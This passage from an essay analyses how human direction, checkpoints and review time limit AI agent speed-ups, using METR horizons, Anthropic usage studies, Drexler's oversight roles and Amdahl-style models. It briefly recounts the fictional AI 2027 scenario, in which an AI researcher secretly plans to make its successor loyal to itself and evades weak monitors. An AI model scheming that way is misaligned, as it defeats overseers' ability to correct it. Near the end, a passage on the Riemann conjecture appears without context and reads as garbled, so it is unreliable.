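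Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than Opus 4.6. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a calculation that converts scores on a general index of AI capability into METR-style horizons. The calculation gives the leading model on 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. METR did not measure that figure, and Naam thinks it is far too high for real work.

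In November 2026 METR published new measurements of AI models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at work that called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

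### Finished work per human hour

Suppose it takes a person one hour to brief an agent on an eight-hour task and review the result. If half the attempts succeed and the person discards the rest, each human hour yields four hours of finished work. At 80% success it yields 6.4 hours. In general, the leverage of a human hour is

success rate × task length / human time

A person doing the work alone has a leverage of 1, so delegation saves time whenever leverage is above 1. The figures of 4 and 6.4 assume that the person can recognise failed work within the hour and discard it without spending more time on it. The next table drops that assumption.

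| What failures cost the person | Leverage at 50% success | Leverage at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the first hour | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Two hours to repair each failure | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Eight hours to redo each failed task by hand | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Two extra hours of checking on every task, to find failures and discard them | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Twenty hours of later damage from each failure nobody noticed | 0.4 | 1.3 |

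Two hours of checking per task takes more of a person's time overall than two hours of repair per failure, because the person has to check the successful tasks too. In the last row, a person whose agent succeeds half the time would do better working alone.

A second attempt at a task the agent has failed may have poor odds, even though running it again appears to take less effort than repairing its work. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, it would have only a one-in-six chance of succeeding when it retried a task it had just failed.

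The 80% column is also hard to reach, because it requires an 80% horizon of eight hours, about eight times what Opus 4.6 had on the February estimate. With that model, a person could choose between one-hour tasks with an 80% success rate and 12-hour tasks with a 50% success rate. If either took an hour to brief and review, the short task would yield an average of 48 minutes of successful work and the long one six hours. Long, unreliable tasks can therefore be the better choice, as long as failures do little harm and the longer task needs no more of the person's time.

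### How often a person has to look

A person who doesn't want to lose a whole day's work to one early mistake can set checkpoints along the way. Liang calculates how far apart these can be. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a run of E steps contains no error is p^E. At 99% per step, 100 steps have a 36.6% chance of coming out right, and at 95% the chance is 0.6%. To keep each stretch of work at a reliability of R, the person must look at least every

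k = log R / log p

steps, rounded down. The table sets R at 80% and considers a task of 1,000 steps. It assumes that the person needs ten minutes at each checkpoint to pick up the thread, plus six seconds to read each step, and it leaves out any stretches that the agent has to repeat.

| Reliability per step | Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints in 1,000 steps | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
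| 95% | 4 | 250 | 43 hours |
| 99% | 22 | 46 | 9.3 hours |
| 99.9% | 223 | 5 | 2.5 hours |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 1 | 1.8 hours |

Each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes errors ten times rarer and the stretches of work between human decisions about ten times longer. For small error rates, the length of a stretch is close to 0.22 divided by the error rate.

Liang nevertheless writes that checkpoints become less frequent "only logarithmically with capability" as agents improve, which doesn't follow from the formula. Liang also assumes that each added nine takes about the same engineering effort, so the spacing between checkpoints would grow exponentially with effort. Even if each nine took ten times as much effort as the one before, spacing would still grow roughly in proportion to effort. Spacing also grows fast in Liang's other model of errors, in which small deviations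 build up like a random walk, because halving the typical deviation quadruples the spacing.

Liang is right that a task ten times as long needs ten times as many checkpoints if reliability is fixed, but reliability can improve. A task of 1,000 steps needs 46 checkpoints at 99% reliability per step, and one of 10,000 steps needs 45 at 99.9%. If errors become rarer as fast as tasks become longer, the number of checkpoints stays about the same, which is one condition for Gustafson's argument to hold.

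The other part is the reading, which keeps human time in the table from falling below 100 minutes because the person still reads all 1,000 steps. Reading 10,000 steps would take nearly 17 hours, no matter how few checkpoints there were. To get the full benefit of a reliable agent, the person has to rely on automatic tests or on reading just a sample or a digest of the steps.

The spacing between checkpoints is also sensitive to the assumptions. An agent that catches four-fifths of its own errors raises its reliability per step from 99% to 99.8%, so the person can check every 111 steps instead of every 22. At 99% per step, a person who wants each stretch to be 95% reliable instead of 80% has to check every five steps. A checkpoint only helps if the person notices the error and has the agent redo the stretch. Otherwise, five stretches that are each 80% reliable have a 33% chance of all being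 right.

### What people delegate in practice

Most instructions to agents lead to much less work than the time horizons suggest they could. Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked after each message before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the user base may have changed the mix of work, and that people may have returned from hobby projects to narrower tasks after the holidays.

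The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more and given it more ambitious work. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

A comparison with METR's figures exaggerates the difference, though, because Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours is measured in human working time, whereas Anthropic timed the agent. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers about five hours of human work. But only one turn in a thousand lasts at least 42 minutes, and the median turn covers about five minutes of human work at the same rate.

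People changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every action in advance and started stepping in when something looked wrong.

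The agent's reasons for stopping give some idea of how much longer its turns could be. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which a person may well want to make. Another 12% of stops were requests for missing passwords or access, and 11% were requests for approval. Users could have dealt with many of these requests at the start.

In Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about eight when people kept control of execution and about 16 when they left execution and most of the planning to Claude.

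The person's knowledge of the subject mattered too.

| User's expertise in the task | Actions per instruction | Words of output per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5 | 600 |
| Expert | 12 | 3,200 |

The difference appeared in every kind of work and at every level of task value. Evidence such as passing tests verified success in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28 to 33% of sessions with users of intermediate or higher expertise. An hour of an expert's direction may therefore accomplish more, although 3,200 words also take five times as long to read as 600. The study doesn't prove that expertise caused the difference. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by how precisely they gave directions, and precise directions could lead to more work regardless of expertise.

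*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For a three-hour task, a 46% success rate yields an average of 83 minutes of finished work. A researcher who spends half an hour on briefing and review gets a leverage of 2.8, compared with 1.4 in March. Leverage doubled because the success rate doubled, with no change in task length.

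The average hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but only 25% of the complex coding tasks for running models. If each task also took three hours and needed half an hour of a researcher's time, leverage would be 4.7 for the checks and 1.5 for the coding.

Naam uses the same OpenAI data to argue that benchmark horizons are a misleading guide to real work. The 26.7-hour estimate is 133 times the 80% horizon that OpenAI found internally, which was therefore about 12 minutes. The corresponding figure for Google is about nine minutes. A 12-minute task at 80% success yields less than ten minutes of finished work on average, so a person who needs ten minutes to explain and check it saves no time.

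Part of the gap comes from differences in the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can use to score them, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. Naam also considers the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. This could greatly affect an 80% horizon, because if a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%.

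The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them led Epoch's index of AI capability. We therefore can't convert longer horizons on benchmarks directly into hours saved at work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training a model. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so each hour of human work was about 1.8 times as productive. The pilot covered only one task, and the result could be quite different for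 work with a less obvious measure of success.

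## Drexler's case for keeping human guidance outside the fast loop

With longer tasks, people make decisions less often, but agents still stop after each task and wait for the next goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argued that research on basic AI technology could avoid this wait. People would send new goals and check results while the machines kept working.

Drexler addressed the worry that if human involvement makes AI research safer but slower, a company in a race might remove people to gain speed. He argued that people can be involved in research in different ways, and only one of them causes delay.

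### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Section 24 of the report gives people three possible roles in research and development.

| Role | What people do | Does the work wait for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Act inside the research process | It may have to |
| Guidance | Set objectives and assess results, to steer the research | No |
| Monitoring | Watch the process, so that they can step in if it becomes unsafe | Only if they step in |

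An engineer who approves every plan before the agents start is participating. Drexler considers participation optional, though it can also improve the work.

People guide the machines through feedback. They try out new components in applications and judge how well they perform. Their judgements help train the systems that do the research, or help the systems that manage it allocate resources. Suppose ten groups of agents are looking for cheaper ways to train models, and a person finds that the methods from two of the groups work badly in practice. The managing system can move computing power from those two groups to the other eight, and no group has to stop and wait for the person's judgement.

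Monitoring covers information flow, resource use and the capabilities of whatever the research delivers. Drexler leaves it to the safety research and experience of the time to determine what monitors should look for.

### Making human advice go further

Section 23 describes ways to get more from the advice people give. AI systems could learn from news, history, law and philosophy to predict what people would approve of. A system would then ask for advice only when it expected people to care about a decision but was unsure what they would think.

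Suppose agents make 1,000 design choices a day, and people would care about 50 of them. If the system can confidently predict the answer for 45 of those, it has to ask about only five. At 15 minutes each, that takes 75 minutes of a person's time instead of 12.5 hours. But if the agents become ten times faster, the system will have to ask 50 questions a day, so the person's time grows with the amount of work unless the predictions improve. Drexler also points out that a model of approval can judge only the consequences someone has predicted. A plan with an unforeseen side effect could pass without the system asking anyone about it.

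Developers can also apply one person's correction to many copies of a system. A correction that takes ten minutes and reaches 10,000 copies uses 0.06 seconds of human time per copy. This works well for recurring errors, but less well in research, where many of the questions are new.

In section 26.7, on engineering design, Drexler argues that human oversight is not an obstacle. The purpose of oversight is to get people what they want, so finding out what they want is part of designing the product. In the design system Drexler sketches, a conversation with the client leads to a technical specification, and a fast inner loop then generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. For a bridge, the loop might test thousands of designs between two conversations about cost and appearance.

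This is a good reason to keep the conversations, but it doesn't shorten them, and Amdahl's law limits a project's speed whether its slow part is valuable or wasteful. Drexler also warns that oversight won't prevent every harm, because people can want things that are bad for them, such as unhealthy food.

### The lag in direction

Under Drexler's proposal, waiting for people no longer limits the machines' speed, but the machines work on old instructions until new ones arrive. Suppose new guidance arrives every seven days and the machines work k times faster than people (not k times faster than their own starting speed). Between updates, they do work that would take people 7k days. That is a week when k is 1, and 350 days, or about a year, when k is 50.

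The lag is longer if guidance takes time to prepare. If a person needs a day to study the results and write new instructions, the machines will have done another 50 days of work by the time the instructions arrive. Just before the next set replaces them, those instructions will be 400 days of work out of date.

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario about AI development, imagines a company in this position. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher at about 50 times human thinking speed. The company's staff can barely follow the work. They have become something like a board of directors, with a year of research to catch up on every week.

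How much the lag matters depends on how long instructions stay good. An instruction to halve the cost of training without losing accuracy might remain useful for years of work, whereas an instruction to explore a new idea may need changing after the first surprising result. Suppose instructions last for an average of 100 days of work before a well-informed person would want to change them, and that this is equally likely to happen on any day of work. If everything the machines do after that point is wasted, the average useful work per set of instructions is

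L × (1 − e^(−kT/L))

where T is the number of days between instructions and L is their average life in days of work. With weekly guidance, the results are as follows.

| Machine speed compared with people (k) | Work done per week | Useful work per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 days | 6.8 days |
| 10 | 70 days | 50 days |
| 50 | 350 days | 97 days |
| 100 | 700 days | 99.9 days |

However fast the machines become, they can never do more than 100 days of useful work a week. This again limits the speedup to L/T, or about 14 times human speed. A firm can raise the limit by setting goals that last longer or by giving guidance more often. Switching from weekly to daily guidance would increase the useful work done by machines running at 50 times human speed from 97 to about 275 days a week. If each round of guidance takes an hour, the switch would take only six more hours of a person's week.

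The assumption that all later work is wasted is pessimistic, because research on an abandoned question can still be useful. But machines that go in the wrong direction may do damage as well as waste effort.

Monitoring can also limit the speed of AI work again if every alarm stops the work. Suppose there is one false alarm for every 100 days of work at human speed, and a person needs half a day to investigate it. At 50 times human speed, the machines do that work in two days and then wait half a day, so their overall speed is 40 times human speed. Even if the machines become faster, their overall speed cannot exceed 200 times human speed. The firm could let them continue during the investigation, but at 50 times human speed they would do another 25 days of work before the person reached a decision.

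### What the argument leaves out

Drexler's argument covers only basic research, meaning work on algorithms, training methods and the tools of AI development. Section 24.7 excludes applications that act on the world. Drexler expects many of these to need repeated rounds of development with extensive human involvement. In medical research, for example, laws and institutional rules often require people to oversee experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients.

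This exclusion greatly limits how much a fast research loop helps the people who use its results. Suppose getting from an idea to a finished product takes twelve months at a human pace, six for basic research and six for application work. If the research becomes 50 times faster, the whole process still takes just over six months, so it is only about twice as fast.

For important actions in the world, Drexler has proposed a slower process in which AI systems offer options and people choose. In a 2018 talk, Drexler gave the example of military planners who ask for plans with different trade-offs between the effect on enemy forces, the danger to civilians and the reaction abroad. The later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* extends this to large projects in general. Competing AI systems propose plans, and people choose among them with the help of AI advisers. Specialised systems then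 carry out limited tasks with set budgets, and people use the results to revise the plans and the goals.

Under the 2019 definitions, choosing a plan in this way counts as participation, because work on the plan can't start until someone has chosen it. The delay may be small if one choice covers months of work. But the arrangement's speed depends on delegating long tasks rather than on keeping people outside the loop.

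### Is basic research separate enough?

Drexler separates research from applications partly because the worry about speed is about research, while the usual worries about harm are about applications. He argues that if research systems don't act on the world, people can let them run fast without much danger.

But research and applications depend on each other even in Drexler's account, since people guide the research partly by seeing how new components perform in applications. If application work moves at a human pace, this feedback arrives slowly. The research loop can use automatic benchmarks in the meantime, but the large gap between benchmark results and performance on companies' own work suggests that benchmarks could misdirect the research. This is less of a problem for some research goals, such as faster training methods, whose value can be measured within the research itself.

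The scenario in *AI 2027* challenges the other half of the separation, that harm comes mainly through applications. The fictional company's best AI researcher is an AI system that works inside the company and is not sold to anyone. It also handles cybersecurity and much of the daily operation, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Weaker AI systems check every line of its code and find warning signs, but the evidence is circumstantial and a rival is only two months behind. The scenario describes a way for research to become dangerous before anyone builds an application, though a fictional story is not evidence of how likely this is.

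Drexler replies to this kind of scenario in the 2019 report, where he describes AI research as the work of many systems with narrow tasks. Developers select systems that don't waste resources on anything else, and other AI systems criticise and monitor them. The safety of the fast loop therefore depends more on whether the research systems really have narrow tasks and whether monitors can understand what they are doing than on the line between research and applications.

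Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that such systems could compete, because many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing the critique, for example, Ngo had to keep updating an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. Ngo argued that developers who insist on components with roles people can specify or understand will lose to developers who let a system learn its own structure. If so, monitoring becomes harder, because Drexler's monitors watch the information that passes between components, and a single large system has fewer points where they can do this.

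Ngo also expected firms to reduce human involvement for efficiency, even in running a company, and reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous. If people guide the work from outside the loop, a firm has less reason to remove them for speed, but it could still remove them if it decides their guidance no longer improves the work.

In section 24 of the report, Drexler considers fully automated AI research and how people could still direct it. In the 2018 talk, he expected AI development to need fewer and fewer human insights over time. Some readers thought he expected people to remain involved in the research itself. Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, took the report to mean that human researchers would still have to apply the machines' insights, and that automating every part of the research would be nobody's first choice.

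In a 2023 retrospective on the report, Drexler noted that research of this kind had not yet happened. Drexler had also expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models had shown that a single technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. This weakens the separation between research and product, because the model that helps with research can also be the product. A firm that improves its research assistant may have improved a product it can sell the next day, so the decision to release a model becomes an important point for human review.

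Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that AI is now speeding up its own development through many tools that researchers combine into automated workflows. It calls the feedback between these tools "human-mediated", so people still take part. Anthropic likewise reports that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that these systems cannot yet design and develop a successor entirely on their own.

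Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak supervisors came closer to the arrangement in section 24, because the agents worked to a rubric that people had written in advance. Their high score did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, but the project was small, so this failure of guidance had minor consequences. A research programme that ran for the equivalent of a year between reviews could build much more on such a result before anyone found the problem.

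## Whether the human part is a fixed share of the work

In the running example, the ceiling of 10 comes from assuming that a person spends an hour on every ten-hour cycle. If that hour shrank to six minutes, the cycle could become up to 100 times as fast.

The share of time that people take up at one moment doesn't show whether the human part is shrinking. Suppose a cycle takes one hour of human time and nine hours of machine time. The human time then falls to six minutes, while better models cut the machine time to 54 minutes. People still account for a tenth of the cycle, but the cycle is ten times faster, and its lower limit, the time it would take if machine work were instant, has fallen from an hour to six minutes. To find out whether a limit will last, researchers have to measure how much human time a given piece of work needs and how easily machine work can replace it.

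### Amdahl's law as a special case

Amdahl's law assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard formula that combines machines and labour with a constant elasticity:

Y = (M^r + D^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

For AI work, let Y be the number of cycles finished per hour. M is the number the machines could finish if direction took no time, and D is the number a person could direct if the machines took no time. When σ is 1/2, r is −1 and the formula becomes

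Y = 1/(1/M + 1/D)

This is Amdahl's law, because 1/M is the machine time per cycle (m/k) and 1/D is the human time (h). In the running example, M is 1/9 and D is 1, which gives one cycle every ten hours.

Other elasticities give other laws. If s is the human share at the start, making the machines k times as productive speeds up the work by

S = (s + (1 − s)k^r)^(1/r)

or by k^(1 − s) when σ is exactly 1. (When σ is not 1/2, s is the human share of the cost, which can differ from the share of time.) The table sets s at 0.1.

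| Elasticity (σ) | Machines 10 times as productive | 100 times | 1,000 times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl) | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 7.2 | 39 | 146 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | 501 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 8.7 | 83 | 816 | no ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1, the ceiling is (1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ)). There is no ceiling if σ is 1 or above. Even below 1, the ceiling can be too high to matter. For example, it is a billion when σ is 0.9 and s is 0.1.

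With an elasticity of 1/2, machine time can substitute for human time only to a limited extent. If the person takes two hours instead of one, the cycle still takes ten hours if the machines are 12.5% faster. If the person takes more than ten hours, no machine is fast enough to make up for it. With an elasticity of 1, about 8% more machine work could offset each halving of human direction, however little direction remained.

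Substitution means agents do more work so that a person can give less guidance. An engineer who wants a faster program could explain which parts to rewrite, or could let agents try 1,000 versions against a timing test. The extra attempts replace the explanation, but they can't replace a decision about whether customers would prefer a faster program or a cheaper one unless the agents can predict the answer.

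The throughput limit for one person with many agents is stricter than Amdahl's law. Under that limit, agents cannot substitute for people at all (the elasticity of substitution is zero), so extra agents wait.

Estimates of the elasticity support a ceiling, at least in the short run. If people start with a tenth of the cost, Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 for AI and human effort in software implies a ceiling of 2.2. The estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour that Jones and Tonetti cite implies one between 4.6 and 10. But they point out that this elasticity changes once firms can automate more tasks. An estimate made while people and machines keep their present tasks may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when machines take over some of the human ones.

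### Weak links

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so every task is essential and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. The model calls the scarce tasks "weak links". The human part of the work is then the tasks that machines don't yet do, and their number can fall.

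Suppose the human hour in the running example consists of ten tasks of six minutes each, such as reading the test results and choosing the next experiment. Automating the first task raises the ceiling from 10 to about 11. Automating the ninth raises it from 50 to 100, and automating the tenth removes the ceiling. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, so slow progress early on is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

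Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates are evidence against a fixed human share. They estimate that if American private businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. In the model, firms switch a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gains come later, because machines have improved at the tasks they do at least three percentage points a year faster than people have.

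The same model predicts that the list of tasks that need people will shrink slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite, but not until about 2060, when the last weak links disappear. In an example close to human direction, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

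Jones accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly, according to the blog post *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), so his dispute with people who expect much faster growth is mainly about bottlenecks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) explains the disagreement this way, and contrasts the large effects that AI researchers expect with a forecast by economists that output will be only 4% higher by 2040. Another blogger, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario.

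Neither forecast can be applied directly to AI research. Jones and Tonetti's history covers the whole economy, including farms and car plants, where much of the work is physical. They also measured which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this step "heroic" and describe the numbers as preliminary.

Their list of tasks also has a fixed length. They treat new ways of working as new procedures for old tasks, and note that when every task is essential, adding tasks could easily reduce output. This matters for human direction because supervising agents is partly new work.

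### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies a company where agents already do much of the work. By August 2026, interactive agents, which employees start and direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

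The summary also reports that engineers were committing code 5.1 times as often as in December 2025. If each commit had needed a fixed amount of human time, they would have had to work about five times as long, so human time per commit must have fallen by roughly four-fifths. But some of that saving probably came from typing less code by hand, which isn't direction, and commits may have become smaller.

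Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. Adopters produced much more code, and people deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than human-written code. The engineers did not adopt agents at random times, so other changes could explain part of the increase.

These results suggest that the human part can shrink quickly. But *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports that waits for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions.

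| Change | Length of the session | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 10 times faster | 8.2 hours | 1.22 |
| Agents infinitely fast | 8 hours | 1.25 |
| Waits halved | 6 hours | 1.67 |
| Waits removed | 2 hours | 5 |

Halving the waits would shorten the session more than making the agents infinitely fast. But although the agents are idle for 80% of the session, people spend only some of that time attending to it. If a person spent 20 minutes of the eight hours thinking about the session and the rest on lunch, meetings and other projects, prompt answers would cut the session to two hours and 20 minutes. With infinitely fast agents as well, it would take 20 minutes, a 30-fold speed-up.

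Agents may sit idle without any loss of output. Suppose each cycle needs two hours of machine work and two hours of a person's attention. Two sessions keep the person fully occupied, and each cycle takes four hours. If the person opens five sessions, each cycle takes ten hours, including six hours waiting for the person. The agents are idle 80% of the time, yet the person still finishes one cycle every two hours. Closing three of the sessions would bring each cycle back to four hours without reducing output.

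In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) makes the related criticism that the study does not cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent costs far less than the person it is waiting for, so it may be sensible to let it sit idle some of the time.

The amount of text agents produce is better evidence of a limit on attention. Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long an employee reading 250 words a minute would take to get through a week's output from their own agents. Hochstein gives the figures by department.

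| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share a person could read in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | all |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | all |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% |

The amount engineers read therefore can't be growing in proportion to what agents write. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would get through about 2% of it. The rest may be safe to skip because automatic tests cover it or it records routine steps, but the figures would be the same if people were overlooking mistakes.

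Employees have also taken on new work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that "meta-work", the work of managing agents, rose from 10% to 22% of interactive Claude sessions. Hochstein reports that it reached 29% in the infrastructure group. People wrote specifications for groups of agents, reviewed their performance and set up one agent to sort the others' requests. The requests need sorting because, as one engineer complained, agents ask for trivial help as urgently as children who want a juice box opened while another child is bleeding.

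Hochstein connects this to an old principle of cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people work with automation. The principle is that new automation changes what people do and often gives them new kinds of work. A model that only removes tasks from a fixed human list leaves out this new work. But meta-work can also save more time than it takes. If an engineer spends five hours building a tool that saves an hour of questions each week, total human time is lower from the sixth week on. The percentages count sessions, so they don't show whether the total time spent directing agents went up or down.

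Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown. Among technical staff who don't manage anyone, the increase was 16%. If people hold these meetings to agree on what they want, agents don't shorten them much.

### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. The company estimates, from ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

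Even if that 26% had taken no time and everything else had gone on as before, the work would have been only 1.35 times as fast. For the maximum speedup to be tenfold, Claude would have to lead 90% of the work. The rise matters more to the dispute than the level, because a share that goes from under 1% to 26% in six months is not constant. But Claude led that work under human supervision, and the estimate doesn't show how much human time the supervision took. The models that produced the ratings may also rate leadership differently than the researchers would.

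### Work that a computer can check

How much human time a project needs also depends on whether a computer can check the result. Liang sorts tasks by whether this is possible and by how novel they are.

| | A computer can check the result | A person has to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work | Simple bug fixes: the agent needs almost no direction | Standard reports: the person reviews the output |
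| Novel work | A new algorithm with a set of tests: the agent corrects many of its own errors, but the person still specifies what is new | Product strategy: the person both specifies and reviews |

Liang expects the burden of human verification to disappear in this kind of work. The goal also needed very little explanation, because Bernhard Riemann had stated the conjecture in 1859. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end, so the project still had a human part, though it was apparently shrinking. Few projects begin with a goal so precise that a computer can check whether it has been met.

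Easy checking also helps only if the agents can come up with ideas worth checking. If they can't, a person has to supply them or the project stops.

A firm's overall human share can fall without any improvement in its agents if the firm shifts toward work that needs less human time. Suppose people account for 2% of the time on projects that a computer can check and 20% on the rest. A firm that spends equal time on both has a human share of 11%. If it spends three-quarters of its time on checkable projects instead, the share falls to 6.5%.

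### Serial steps in the machine part

Even if people's part of the work shrinks to almost nothing, adding agents may not make a project much faster. In the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, teams with assigned subtasks had a median speed-up of only 1.36 over a single agent. When the agents chose their own subtasks, the median was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent.

The self-organised agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced each other's work and started writing functions before the code those functions depended on existed. Their work failed a median of 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks. They also exchanged more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. Their one advantage was that agents that finished early could take over work from slow ones.

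In the running example, a team that did the machine work 1.36 times as fast would cut it from nine hours to 6.6, and the whole cycle to 7.6. The human hour would then be only 13% of the cycle. Removing it would save one hour, while speeding up the machine work by another 1.36 times would save 1.75 hours. The human hour would still limit the total speedup to 10 times, but such a project would be very far from that limit.

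On the most serial jobs, teams of agents with assigned subtasks used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process, but were only 1.13 times as fast. Faster models would shorten the steps that must be done in order, so the limit applies much more to adding agents than to improving them.

The difference between 1.36 and 0.88 also shows that direction can be useful. Teams whose work was sensibly divided for them were about 1.5 times as fast as teams without that help. The researchers divided the work in this experiment, but a better planning agent might do it instead, which would leave people with one fewer task.

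### Measuring it directly

An experiment could settle much of this by measuring human time against project size. Researchers would give people projects of one kind, such as moving a program from one database to another, that would take a skilled person 10, 100 or 1,000 hours without AI. They would assign people at random to models from three successive generations and record attention time separately from waiting time. For each model, they would then fit the curve

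h = c × E^α

where E and α are the project's size and the exponent, as in Liang's simulations, and c shows how much direction the model needs in general.

Suppose a person spends one hour directing a 10-hour project. If α is 1, as Liang predicts, a 1,000-hour project needs 100 hours of direction. If α is 0.5 it needs 10 hours, and if α is 0 it still needs one. These differences are large enough to show up even if some people take two or three times as long as others. Distinguishing an α of 1 from an α of 0.9 would take many more participants, because the larger project would need 63 hours of direction at 0.9, compared with 100 at 1.

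How c changes between model generations matters just as much. If each new model halves c, and firms respond by handing over projects four times as large, human time per project doubles each generation when α is 1 and stays the same when α is 0.5. Rapid progress would therefore still be possible with α at 1 if c fell fast enough, and an α below 1 would help little if c stopped falling.

METR's pilot experiment suggests that c fell from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 for one kind of task, but it can't provide evidence about α.

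Company records could supply larger samples, but people choose which projects to give to agents. They may hand over the largest ones only when they trust the model and the work is easy to check, which would make α look lower than it is. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with work that has no automatic tests, such as designing a new product, since a low exponent for database changes might not apply to such work.

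They would also have to hold quality constant by having independent reviewers look for errors in the finished projects without knowing which model was used. Otherwise, human time could fall simply because people had stopped checking the work carefully.

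## Whether quicker human checks still catch errors

Suppose a firm cuts the time a person spends reviewing each piece of AI work from 20 minutes to two. One person can then review 240 pieces in an eight-hour day instead of 24, but this tenfold rise in the limit on output is real only if the two-minute review still finds the mistakes. Digests, large batches and long delegated tasks also save human time only if people still find the mistakes.

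### An illustrative model of review time

Assume that a review of t minutes catches an error with probability

1 − e^(−t/10)

Suppose a ten-minute review catches 63% of errors and a 20-minute review catches 86%. Suppose also that 5% of items are faulty and that the reviewer divides 480 minutes equally among the day's items. These numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off between reviewing more items and catching a larger share of their errors.

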